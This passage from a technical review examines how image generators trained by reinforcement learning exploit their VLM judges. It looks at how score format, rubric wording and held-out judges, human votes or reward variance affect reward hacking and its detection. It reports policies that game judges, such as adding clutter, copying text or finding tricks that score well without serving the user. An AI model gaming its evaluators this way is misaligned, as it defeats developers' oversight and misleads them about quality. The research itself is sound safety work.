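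As the reward levelled off, fewer groups passed this check. This fits the earlier argument that real differences within a group shrink as training succeeds, leaving mostly the judge's errors. NVIDIA responded by switching to harder prompts. *RubricRM* (2026) found that a similar filter also helps when training a judge, because groups with nearly equal continuous rewards could destabilise training and removing them made it steadier. NVIDIA's design is one way to handle small gaps, but NVIDIA does not compare its whole numbers with floats or yes/no answers, so this doesn't establish which format is safest.

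### The case for finer scores

In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026), who work on Alibaba's Z-Image generator, argue that coarse scores throw away useful information. Their annotators rate images from 1 to 5 separately on match with the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. The annotators first choose a level using example images. Then they compare images for the same prompt that got the same level, and move an image up or down by half a point if they can tell it apart from the others.

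The judge is a VLM that assigns a probability to each possible score. Jin and colleagues use the average of these scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the number the VLM writes. For example:

| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Written score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Image B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 4.2 |

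The written scores tie, but image B has the higher expected score. When Jin and colleagues trained judges with reinforcement learning, expected scores led to better agreement with people than written ones.

Jin and colleagues' results also suggest that small gaps between scores can carry real information. Before training, a judge with 27 billion parameters agreed with people on 74.4% of all pairs and on 95.4% of pairs that people had rated more than half a point apart. Training raised these figures to 89.6% and 98.9%, so most of the improvement must have come from closer pairs. However, they used their own annotations for both training and testing, and other people might not agree with their annotators' fine distinctions.

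They then trained an image generator on a smaller, 9-billion-parameter version of the judge. Professional annotators compared images from the trained and original generators on 400 prompts, without knowing which was which. The annotators chose the trained generator more often than the original, by a margin of 41.3 percentage points. If there were no ties, that would mean it won about 71% of comparisons.

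This is good evidence that training on a fine score can produce images people like better. But Jin and colleagues did not train a generator on rounded scores, so the gain could come from the better judge rather than the finer scale. Instead of GRPO, they also used a method that calculates how each small change to an image would affect the judge's score and adjusts the generator accordingly. This requires a continuous score, because a tiny change usually has no effect on a rounded one. The method may also steer the generator more directly toward the judge's errors.

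*Uniworld-V2* (2025) trains an image editor on expected scores from 0 to 5, using a VLM with no special training as the judge. Research on language models supports this method. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that keeping only the most likely score discards the rest of the judge's probability distribution. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that expected scores beat written ones mainly because they break ties. When the written scores differed, both methods were about equally accurate.

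The same precision can expose training to a bias that rounding would hide. Suppose a slightly glossier image raises the probability of a 5 from 0.20 to 0.21 and lowers the probability of a 4 by the same amount. The VLM still writes 4, but the expected score rises from 4.20 to 4.21. If the images in a group are otherwise equal, GRPO's normalization can make that 0.01 difference push the model towards gloss as strongly as a much larger difference would.

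In Hong and colleagues' tests on pairs of clean and flawed images, UnifiedReward, which writes its scores as text, often gave ties but ranked the clean image first in 78% of the other pairs. HPS, which gives continuous scores, never tied and did little better than chance. The two judges differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of score format.

### How VLMs use a fine scale

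A judge that can write any decimal may still use only a few. Most of the evidence on this comes from language models that score text. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, asked GPT-5-mini to score the same answers on 13 numerical scales. They converted every score to a range from 0 to 100 and compared it with the result on a scale from 0 to 5. Combining their six main benchmarks gives these totals for 2,284 answers:

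| Scale | Answers whose score moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 9.6% |
| 0 to 100 | 10.7% |
| 0 to 1000 | 10.2% |
| 0 to 1 | 15.6% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 19.4% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 24.0% |

Going from 10 to 1,000 made little difference, while the narrow decimal ranges changed more scores. Some of this may be variation between runs, since on one benchmark the range from 0.74 to 1.48 changed 28.8% of scores in the main experiment but only 13.8% in a later one.

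The judge also seems to give round numbers more often. An average of 16.0% of scores moved by more than 10 points on a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, compared with 81.5% on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. This is probably because the judge often gives 7.0 to an excellent answer, which converts to 100 out of 100 on the first scale but 80 on the second. A developer who asks for floats may therefore get a few common values instead of a smooth scale.

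Scores also tend to bunch near the top. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen judges gave most mathematical solutions close to 10 out of 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used much more of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that on a scale from 1 to 5, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge gave both responses the same score in about 42% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 did so in 69%.

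The same study found that when a judge scored a response ten times, at least one rating in five differed from the most common one. This noise can matter a lot under GRPO if most scores tie. Suppose 23 of 24 equally good images get a 9 and the last one gets an 8 by chance. That image then gets an advantage of −4.8, while each of the others gets +0.2. A finer score could help, because many small random differences would replace one large one.

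VLMs seem fairly consistent when they judge the same images again, though fewer measurements exist. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026), Claude compared pairs of images three times. Its answers changed in 0.95% of trials for colourfulness, 1.27% for overall preference and 1.90% for contrast.

*MultiBanana* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, reports a standard error below 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 10 across three runs. This is the error in a generator's total score, which averages many images, so scores for single images may vary much more. The benchmark's two judges, GPT and Gemini, agreed only moderately on visual quality, with a correlation of 0.58. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that the image judge VIEScore ranks images reliably as long as its instructions stay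 the same.

Even small changes in score can alter a ranking. *OpenVAM* (2026) used a VLM to compare written explanations with reference answers, and repeated the scoring three times. The average change was at most 0.021, but the rank correlations (Kendall's tau) were only about 0.8. With few ties, this means roughly one pair in ten changed order. The images in a GRPO group all come from the same prompt, so many of them will have scores close enough to change order too.

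Random changes like these mostly cancel over many groups, unlike a consistent error such as HPS's higher score for the flawed chair image.

*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) uses the probabilities behind a VLM's score to estimate its uncertainty. An expected score of 3 could mean that the judge put all its probability on 3, or that it split it evenly between 1 and 5. Jin and colleagues use only the expected score to train their generator, so the training treats both cases the same.

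### The formats compared

Float scores probably give a generator more errors to exploit than coarser scores from the same judge, especially when GRPO magnifies small score differences. A coarser score hides small errors but keeps those large enough to change the answer, and it can also hide real improvements. A better judge with a fine score can still be safer than a poor judge with a coarse one. In the table, the levels are for a single image's reward, and the evidence comes from images unless marked otherwise.

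| Format | Levels | Ties | What a generator can exploit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 2 | Very common | Errors large enough to change the answer | An image passed as a clock showing 4:45 because the time was written on it; in language models, yes/no rewards delayed hacking |
| Ten yes/no answers, averaged | 11 | Common | Questions the judge gets wrong, and anything the checklist omits | Feng and colleagues: 84.68% on GenEval, against 81.70% with continuous scores; no test for hacking |
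| One whole number from 0 to 10 | 11, often fewer in use | Common | Errors that move the score by a full point | Bunching and ties in language-model judges |
| Several whole numbers, weighted | Hundreds or more | Uncommon | Aspects with low weights, such as style | NVIDIA: used in a large training run; no comparison of formats |
| Written float | Many in theory, fewer in use | Depends on the judge's favourite values | Errors that move the score to another favourite value | Yuan and colleagues: used in training, but not tested separately |
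| Expected score from probabilities | Practically continuous | Rare | Even slight, consistent biases | Jin and colleagues: people preferred the trained generator; no comparison with rounded scores |
| Learned preference score | Practically continuous | Rare | Even slight, consistent biases | Wang and colleagues: images collapsed under HPSv2 while the score rose; no coarse version of the same judge |
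| Group win rate | One per image in the group | Rare, unless the judge can call a tie | Consistent biases, however slight | Wang and colleagues: less drift, but most of the benchmark gain came from a new judge |

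## How does the wording of a rubric change what can be exploited?

A generator trained on a rubric improves at whatever the questions cover, and its reward doesn't fall if it neglects everything else. Even if a judge can detect an unwanted object, the object lowers the reward only if a question covers it. The clearest evidence comes from Arena, where Ban and colleagues changed the questions but kept the generator, the judge and the training prompts the same.

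### Questions about what is present

Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) developed Arena's checklists in *Arena-T2I Hard*, and Ban and colleagues reused them in their later training runs. The language model that writes the questions is told to cover every detail of the prompt, one attribute at a time, and not to ask about anything the prompt doesn't mention or imply. This stops it from inventing requirements, but images usually lose no points for unrequested objects as a result.

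One prompt is for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a forgotten cup of tea. A generator trained on these questions and a preference score also drew a solid wooden toy horse on the table. Ban and colleagues suggest that extra objects like this make the requested ones easier to recognise.

Suppose the checklist asks "Are there toys in the image?" and "Are toys formed by the steam?" If the image showed only faint shapes in steam, the judge might answer "no" to the first question. The wooden horse makes a "yes" almost certain, and the steam shapes can still earn the second point. If the second question were "Are all the toys formed by the steam?", the image would lose that point because of the horse.

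The criterion "exactly one white cat" from Feng and colleagues is stricter than "Is there a white cat?" An image with two white cats would fail the first but pass the second.

Dependencies between questions may add to the clutter, because a "no" on one question also fails every question that depends on it. In Arena's training checklists, the question with the most direct dependants has 6.3 on average, so making a main object unmistakable can protect several points at once.

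Ignoring the links leaves a different loophole, because an image without the requested hat could still pass "Is the hat red?" if the judge looks at a red scarf. Ban, Xie and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, with and without the links, using PickScore as the other half of the reward. The version that ignored the links won 45.8% of comparisons against the version that used them. Replacing the prompt-specific questions with the same 15 general ones for every prompt also lowered the win rate by 3.4 percentage points.

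After training on presence questions alone, FLUX.2-dev had a win rate over the base model of only 0.366 according to Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.367 according to GPT-5.4. Its images lost fine detail, which the questions don't cover, but also requested styles and scenery, which the questions do cover.

The number of questions about each detail may explain the second loss. Another Arena prompt is for a colouring-book page with a symmetrical mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. Nine of its 16 presence questions are about those four objects, and only one is about the colouring-book style. A glossy, full-colour mandala with everything else right would still score 15/16, or 0.94. Style has so little weight only because it takes up few words in the prompt.

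Adding a preference score to the reward can improve the checklist score as well. When Ban, Xie and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on presence questions alone, its checklist score rose by 6.8% and its PickScore fell by 2.5%. When they added PickScore to the reward, the checklist score rose by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%.

Small differences in phrasing seem to matter less when a checklist only measures finished models. Ban, Xie and colleagues had a second language model write new questions for 310 difficult prompts. The scores of all 11 commercial generators fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but no generator moved more than one place in the ranking. They didn't train on either set of questions, so the test doesn't show whether a policy would find loopholes in one set that the other lacks.

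### Questions about what should be absent

To discourage unwanted additions, Ban and colleagues wrote a second checklist of constraint questions, where "yes" means the image respects the user's limits. The full version has a question for each thing the user ruled out, and checks of the background and style. It always ends with a general question about whether the image is "free of prominent objects, scenery, or decorative details" that the prompt did not request.

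The MaurzTV logo has five constraint questions. The badge with the starry sky would pass the three about the name, the round shape and the logo style, but fail the one that requires a background that is "completely plain, white, or transparent, with nothing else added". The general question is harder to answer, because the user asked for a space theme and a starry sky arguably belongs to it. The badge therefore scores 3/5 or 4/5, depending on how the judge reads "request".

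The wooden horse on the tea table would clearly fail the general question. But a generator can also exploit constraint questions, because the easiest way to pass them is to leave things out. When Ban and colleagues applied them to every prompt, the generator stopped adding unwanted decorations, but in one example it also replaced a harmless background with flat white.

Their solution was to apply the constraint questions only where the user seems to want nothing extra. Before training, a language model reads each prompt and gives it one of three labels:

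- **Strict**, for prompts that leave little room for additions, such as "top down pixel trader space ship with no background". About 31% of the training prompts got this label.
- **Neutral**, for prompts in between, such as a request for Seattle in the style of the illustrator Richard Scarry, with three named landmarks or objects. These made up about 44%.
- **Open**, for short prompts that invite embellishment, such as "cat in red moccasins". These made up about 24%.

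Only strict prompts count towards the constraint reward. Whether a prompt is labeled strict depends on the prompt alone, so the generator can't change the label by altering its images.

The table gives win rates over the untrained FLUX.2-dev. Each reward includes a preference score and presence questions, and the rows differ only in the constraint questions.

| Constraint questions | Arena's preference model, judged by Gemini | PickScore, judged by Gemini | Arena's preference model, judged by GPT-5.4 | PickScore, judged by GPT-5.4 |
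|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.537 |
| For every prompt | 0.605 | 0.520 | 0.556 | 0.499 |
| For strict prompts only | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.561 | 0.611 |

Limiting the questions to strict prompts helped in all four columns, though only slightly in the third. With PickScore, applying the questions to every prompt was worse than not using them. In the first column, the 95% confidence intervals of the last two rows overlap slightly (0.580 to 0.630 and 0.617 to 0.666), and each version was trained only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

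Asking constraint questions only on strict prompts has a less certain benefit over asking none. With Gemini as the judge, the benefit was large for Arena's preference model and negligible for PickScore, but the reverse was true with GPT-5.4. On 791 prompts from a public benchmark, the win rate was 0.556 without constraint questions, 0.499 with them on every prompt and 0.563 with them on strict prompts only. The evidence that asking them on every prompt does harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that targeted questions help. Ideogram-4 had more favourable results with Arena's preference model, where adding the targeted questions raised its win rate from 0.401 to 0.553 as judged by Gemini and from 0.579 to 0.623 as judged by GPT-5.4.

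The method also depends on correct labels. An image with the wooden horse loses a point if the language model labels the steam prompt strict, but again loses nothing if the label is neutral. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts and agreed with the language model 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict. The language model missed 22 of the 122 prompts they considered strict, and it gave the strict label to 20 others that they thought left more freedom.

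A judge may miss a fault even when the question names it explicitly. The style question for the logo covers whether the image avoids "drifting toward photorealistic or cinematic rendering", yet unwanted photorealism was one of the two recurring faults in the FLUX.2-dev model trained with these questions. Some of the affected prompts may not have been strict, and a judge given only one image may not detect a gradual drift.

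A general instruction can leave the same gap in many checklists, as it does with garbled lettering, the other recurring fault. Feng and colleagues tell their language model not to write a question about lettering unless the prompt requires lettering. This avoids pointless questions, but an image with nonsense text on a napkin then loses a point only if the judge penalizes the text under a broader heading, such as aesthetic quality.

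### One question about artifacts

Hong and colleagues' ArtifactReward scores an image by the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, answers "no" to a single question about artifacts. The first version of the question was "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?"

They then improved the wording by automatic prompt optimisation, using about 200 images that people had identified as clean or flawed:

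1. The VLM answers the current question for every image.
2. The program collects the images it gets wrong, such as a clean image with a probability of "yes" above one half.
3. A language model looks at a sample of these errors, suggests why the wording failed and rewrites it.
4. The program scores every version by how much probability the VLM gives to the correct answers.
5. It keeps the best versions and repeats the process.

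The VLM's weights stay fixed and only its instructions change. The final instructions ask it to look for "unintentional digital artifacts", especially irregular lighting, badly placed objects, blending errors and other anomalies that affect realism, and to disregard "deliberate artistic styles or intentional surreal elements".

Under the first wording, the VLM could count a cartoon as unrealistic, which would push the generator towards photographs. The final wording removes much of that pressure, but it also allows faults to be excused as intentional. ArtifactReward receives the image without the user's prompt, so it has to infer what was intended. A melted bicycle might pass as surrealism if the rest of the picture looks dreamlike enough. The final wording also doesn't mention extra limbs or misshapen objects, which were among the most visible faults in Hong and colleagues' earlier runs,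 so the VLM has to recognise them as "anomalies".

With the final wording, ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs described earlier, with two ties. ImageReward, the best of the other judges, did so in 133. Hong and colleagues don't describe a separate set of images for testing the optimised wording, so ArtifactReward may be less accurate on new images.

Adding ArtifactReward to the training reward made the images more realistic in every case. The table shows scores from GPT-4o on the WISE benchmark for the smaller Janus-Pro generator.

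| Original reward | Realism without ArtifactReward | Realism with it | Aesthetics without it | Aesthetics with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.612 | 0.547 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.440 | 0.507 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.506 | 0.510 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.596 | 0.521 |

The aesthetic score fell whenever HPS was part of the reward. Hong and colleagues attribute this to less exaggerated colour, so part of the drop may only mean that the generator stopped exploiting the aesthetic score. The larger generator showed the same pattern with HPS, as realism rose from 0.475 to 0.661 and aesthetics fell from 0.653 to 0.582.

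GPT-4o is a weak judge of anatomy, so a second measure is useful. Hong and colleagues also measured how plausible the images were with EvalAlign, a benchmark that uses a VLM fine-tuned on human annotations as its judge. The larger generator scored 0.869 before training, 0.854 after training on HPS alone and 1.068 after training on HPS and ArtifactReward.

These results show that a dedicated question about artifacts helps, but we can't tell how much the rewording contributed because Hong and colleagues don't report the first version's accuracy or a training run that used it. The final version still gets 39 of the 202 pairs wrong, and a generator could exploit those errors.

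### Rules learned from human choices

*AutoRubric-T2I* derives its rules from human preferences, so that nobody has to guess which questions matter. It starts with 256 pairs of images for which people's choices are known, selected for clear preferences and varied prompts. Gemini 3 Flash explains why people might have preferred the winning image in each pair and turns its explanations into general rules. A smaller VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, then checks every image against every rule. An image's score is a weighted sum of the answers:

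s = Σ wⱼ × P("yes" to rule j)

Logistic regression chooses the weights by minimising:

λ Σ |wⱼ| + Σ log(1 + e^(−dᵢ))

Here dᵢ is the preferred image's score minus the rejected image's score in pair i. The second term is small when the preferred images score clearly higher. It comes from the same Bradley–Terry formula that learned preference models use, but here the score is built from answers to written rules. The first term adds a penalty of λ for every unit of weight. A rule that barely improves the prediction doesn't offset this penalty, so its weight becomes exactly zero and the program drops it.

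The program keeps up to 20 rules with positive weights, because a negative weight would reward the generator for breaking a rule. It then picks 16 pairs that the current rules rank incorrectly, has Gemini write new rules to explain them, and fits the weights again. After ten rounds, it keeps the rules that did best on a separate set of pairs.

Finding missing rules helped more than weighting the existing ones. AutoRule, a simpler method that weights all its rules equally, agreed with people 59.1% of the time on MMRB2, a benchmark of human choices between images. Pruning the rules and giving them positive weights raised agreement to 60.1%. Using better starting pairs and repeatedly revising the rules based on errors raised it to 62.5%.

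*AutoRubric-T2I* then compared these rules with HPSv3 as rewards for training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Both sets of rules in the table came from HPSv3's preference data.

| Test | Untrained | HPSv3 | AutoRule | *AutoRubric-T2I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIIF, short prompts | 65.3 | 68.8 | 69.1 | 71.6 |
| TIIF, long prompts | 62.7 | 64.3 | 67.2 | 67.9 |
| UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.0 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 62.7 |
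| UniGenBench++, long prompts | 64.0 | 62.6 | 66.3 | 66.9 |

Both tests measure how well images follow instructions. The learned rules beat HPSv3 on all four rows, but on three of them AutoRule achieved most of the same gain. The written rules were also used with a newer VLM than the one inside HPSv3, so their wording doesn't explain all of the gain. When 30 people chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts, they picked the image from the *AutoRubric-T2I* generator 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

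HPSv3 was a worse reward than the learned rules, even though it predicted choices in its own test data more accurately (74.0% against 63.9%).

In the earlier HPSv3 example, the prompt asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball, and the generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt. The generator trained on the learned rules drew only the two objects.

That result is a little surprising given the rules. None of the 19 rules learned for this VLM from HPSv3's data deals directly with unrequested objects. The rule with the largest weight, 1.52, is about realistic and sophisticated lighting. Three rules about including everything the user requested have a combined weight of only 0.62. Another rule, with a weight of 0.76, puts composition and atmosphere above literal accuracy, such as the number of objects, if that makes the image much more attractive.

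The learned rules keep some of the taste that generators exploit in preference models, but they have the advantage that a developer can read a bad rule and delete it. The last rule is also hard to answer with yes or no, because a single image doesn't show what accuracy the generator gave up to make it look better.

### Rewriting "looks realistic"

Suppose a developer asks a judge to rate how realistic an image looks, from 0 to 1. "Realistic" could mean that the image resembles a photograph, that its objects are physically possible or that it has no visible defects. A generator can raise the score by satisfying whichever meaning is easiest, and photographic lighting is probably easier to produce than correct hands.

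Switching to yes/no answers wouldn't fix this. One of Feng and colleagues' example criteria combines sharp focus, realistic lighting, natural textures and the absence of artifacts in a single yes/no question. Once one obvious defect makes the answer "no", further defects don't change it.

The table shows different wordings of the criterion for an invented prompt, "two cyclists resting by a stone bridge, storybook illustration". Each row adds a question to the ones above it.

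| Question | Exploit it closes | Exploit it may open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the image a storybook illustration? | Photographic lighting and textures as a substitute for the requested style | Nearly photographic images with a few visible brushstrokes |
| Does every person have at most two arms and two legs? | Duplicated limbs | Limbs hidden behind bicycles, or people too small to check |
| Are two cyclists clearly visible from head to foot? If not, the limb question also counts as "no". | Hidden limbs and tiny figures | Stiff, full-length poses, or a third cyclist to make sure that two are visible |
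| Are there exactly two people and two bicycles? | Extra cyclists | Figures spread far apart so that they are easy to count |
| Is the image free of prominent objects that the user did not request? | Other clutter | A bare bridge on an empty background |

The third question closes a loophole by requiring full-length figures, which the user never asked for. It could therefore penalise a good illustration that seats the cyclists behind a low wall. Feng and colleagues found invented requirements in fewer than 1% of their automatically written criteria, but a developer trying to stop an exploit may add one on purpose. Here, it would be better to require only that both cyclists are easy to recognise and accept that some limbs will be hidden.

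Whether the last question counts should depend on the prompt. This prompt doesn't specify the scenery, so Arena's system would probably treat it as neutral and not count the question. The question would count if the user had added "nothing else in the picture".

The limb question uses a count because VLMs have done badly at judging whether a pose is physically possible. Counting limbs may be easier, but it doesn't detect a knee that bends the wrong way. The fourth question could also fail on tangled bicycles, which were among the objects that Feng and colleagues' judge miscounted.

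A flat, dull drawing could still pass all five questions. The developer could add questions about colour, light and composition, but Ban, Xie and colleagues found that replacing PickScore with a checklist of aesthetic questions lowered the result by 1.7 percentage points and took about ten times as much computation. Keeping a preference score alongside the checklist worked better, although it brings back the preference model's biases.

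## How can exploitation be detected when the score keeps rising?

The reward rises both when images improve and when the generator exploits the judge, so detecting exploitation requires evidence other than the reward. The usual starting point is a held-out judge, which scores the generator's images but isn't used to train it. If the reward keeps rising while the held-out judge's score falls, the generator has probably learned something that only the training judge rewards.

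In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw this method both work and fail in one set of experiments on language models. They used the large language model gpt-oss-120b as the held-out judge and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores, then trained other language models against those smaller judges.

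Most policies trained on the smaller judges that gave a score immediately eventually got a 9 from the training judge, but gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same policies peaked and then fell. A larger training judge delayed the fall without preventing it. Comparing the two judges' scores over training would have revealed the problem.

Both curves kept rising with the other judges, which reasoned in writing before scoring. gpt-oss-120b's scores climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read about 100 of one policy's responses and found that it had learned a general trick that earned high scores without serving the user. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the trick didn't help. The same policy, with only 8 billion parameters, also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

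One reason is that the reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained without that reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well (85.1 instead of 85.9 out of 100), but policies trained on that judge no longer scored well with gpt-oss-120b, so the gap between the curves reappeared. A held-out judge is therefore a weaker check if the training judge learned from it, and measuring agreement between the two may not reveal the problem. Neither judge had learned from GPT-4.1, though, so this explains only part of the failure.

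### Two judges, opposite verdicts

Ban and colleagues evaluated their image generators with two held-out judges, which sometimes gave opposite results. The table shows win rates over the base model.

| Run | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideogram-4, presence questions and Arena's preference model | 0.401 | 0.579 |
| Ideogram-4, presence questions and PickScore | 0.524 | 0.451 |
| FLUX.2-dev, reward published with DiffusionNFT | 0.290 | 0.396 |

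A developer with only Gemini would have dropped the first run and perhaps kept the second, while one with only GPT-5.4 would have done the reverse. Each figure comes from 1,000 prompts, so sampling error is about 3 percentage points, far too little to explain an 18-point gap. Ban and colleagues don't report which kinds of images caused the split.

The judges did agree that the third run was a failure. Its reward combined PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP, with checks of objects and lettering in two of the five training stages. The judges also agreed that training on preference scores alone damaged Ideogram-4. So either judge would probably catch a collapse, and a second judge is most useful when the result is fairly close to 0.5.

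Switching judges can also move every score without changing the comparison. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems keep track of projects, replaced a GPT judge with a Claude judge for some of its questions. The scores fell by 9.2 to 15.3 points, but the gaps between systems stayed similar. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of language models, switching judges did change the comparison. One judge found unsupported claims at almost the same rate in two models' answers (0.25 and 0.26), while a stronger judge from the same family found rates of 0.56 and 0.41. A trained generator's score therefore means little without the base model's score from the same judge, and even that comparison may need a second judge.

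### What people preferred

Arena's leaderboard provides a check that doesn't depend on a VLM. Its users' blind votes produce a score for each generator. By the standard Elo formula, a lead of d points implies this win rate:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Ban and colleagues entered three of their trained models. The first FLUX.2-dev model in the table is the one trained with targeted constraint questions. The final one combines the first model's weights, by averaging, with those of a later model trained with vetoes against garbled text and unwanted photorealism. The last two columns show the judges' results for the versions trained with Arena's preference model.

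| Model | Arena score, untrained | Arena score, trained | Win rate implied by the gain | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, first model | 1132.8 | 1190.3 | 0.58 | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| FLUX.2-dev, final model | 1132.8 | 1202.1 | 0.60 | 0.660 | 0.572 |
| Ideogram-4 | 1204.0 | 1223.5 | 0.53 | 0.553 | 0.623 |

People rated all three models as improved, so the gains didn't come only from exploiting the judges. But neither judge reliably predicted the size of the gain. GPT-5.4's estimate was closer on FLUX.2-dev, while Gemini's was closer on Ideogram-4, where GPT-5.4's was almost 10 points too high.

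The final FLUX.2-dev model's 69-point Arena gain is uncertain because the two scores behind it have margins of 14 and 13 points. If these are independent 95% margins, the 95% interval for the gain is about 50 to 88 points, or a win rate between 0.57 and 0.62. Gemini's 0.660 is above that range, even allowing for its own sampling error, while GPT-5.4's 0.572 is just inside it.

Differences between the two kinds of test could also explain part of the gap. Arena's users compared the trained model with generators from many companies, not with its own untrained version, and the Elo formula assumes that those results carry over to a direct comparison between the two versions. The users also wrote their own prompts, while the 1,000 test prompts had passed a filter that removed any that were very short, not in English or dependent on obscure names.

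Selection probably raised Gemini's figures too, because Gemini had picked the best of each run's five saved versions on the same prompts. If the five versions were equally good and their sampling errors were independent, picking the highest would add about 1.5 points on average, a small part of the 6-point gap. On 791 prompts from a public benchmark, which played no part in the selection, the final model's win rate was 0.601. Ban and colleagues attribute the lower figure to simpler prompts. Each result comes from a single random seed.

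Gemini 3.5 Flash also filtered the training and test prompts and expanded each test prompt before the generators used it. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* warns that a leaderboard no longer measures what its developers intended if one model both helps to build the systems and grades them. It adds that systems improved with a judge's help often get better ratings from people too. The Arena results fit both points, because people confirmed the improvement in FLUX.2-dev but apparently found it smaller than Gemini did.

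Human comparisons also miss problems. The training reward came from a preference model trained on Arena votes, so catering to a taste that Arena's users share, such as one for attractive faces, could raise both the reward and the leaderboard score. Voters may also overlook that an image lacks a detail requested in a long prompt. Asking other people specific questions about each image would help with both problems.

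### Why another judge can make the same mistake

A held-out judge from another company may still share some of the training judge's errors. The best evidence comes from language models. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with other language models as judges. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On new questions, the model trained with this judge refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known before training.

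Judges from four different labs shared this blind spot. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges didn't help. The two policies trained on it stopped naming 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

The loss did not show in the usual totals. The judges' policies withheld about as many answers they knew as policies trained on random rejections to say "I don't know" equally often, but far more of the answers they withheld were about former states. Yue and Vance also found that a judge's mistakes about single answers hardly spread to new questions, whereas mistakes about a whole category did. If image generators behave similarly, separate results for categories such as hands, lettering or illustration should reveal damage sooner than an overall win rate.

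*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges of text in several languages, found the same kind of overlap. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its five best judges agreed with each other at 0.46 but with people at only 0.28. When one judge was wrong, at least one other was wrong about the same comparison 69% of the time. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave a verdict that people rejected, mostly because the judges saw a difference where people saw a tie. Judges from the same model family agreed with each other about as much as judges from different families. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found that, contrary to expectation, using a judge from another family did not make errors more independent.

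Image judges can overlap just as much in the flaws they miss. On Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs of clean and flawed images, the object detector scored both images the same in 143 pairs and the prompt-matching VLM did so in 149, so at least 90 pairs must have tied under both judges. If a generator trained on the detector began to produce the flaws in those shared ties, the VLM would not help as a held-out judge.

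Sometimes exploitation can be detected only by checking answers against known correct ones. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained language models to answer questions from retrieved documents, using easily computed word-based measures in place of the criteria that judges score. The policies learned to copy long passages. A judge that checks answers only against the documents would rate the copied text as highly faithful, and so would a second judge with the same definition of faithfulness. But accuracy on questions about medical research fell from 0.51 before training to 0.21 after it. Across twelve policies, more copying went with lower accuracy (correlation −0.74).

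For images, the equivalent of an answer key is a set of pairs in which people have already identified the flawed image. Running both judges on these pairs shows how many errors they share. An average score wouldn't be enough, because opposite errors can cancel out. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) describes a judge that rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones, yet estimated accuracy at 20.8% when the true figure was 20.4%.

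### Shrinking spread and shrinking variety

Developers can also look at how much the reward varies. Wu, Gao and colleagues at ByteDance, in *RewardDance* (2025), treat low variance late in training as a sign of collapse, in which the generator makes uniform images that all score well. They trained five VLM judges with 1 to 26 billion parameters. Each judge compares a new image with a good reference image for the same prompt, and the reward is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether the new image is better.

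They trained FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's own Seedream 3.0 against these judges. In the Seedream runs, they also tracked the variance of the reward over windows of 1,000 training steps. People then checked whether the images showed the key elements of 240 prompts. The second column shows how often each judge picked the image people preferred in public data from other sources.

| Judge | Judge's accuracy | FLUX.1-dev, human score | Seedream 3.0, human score |
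|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion parameters | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

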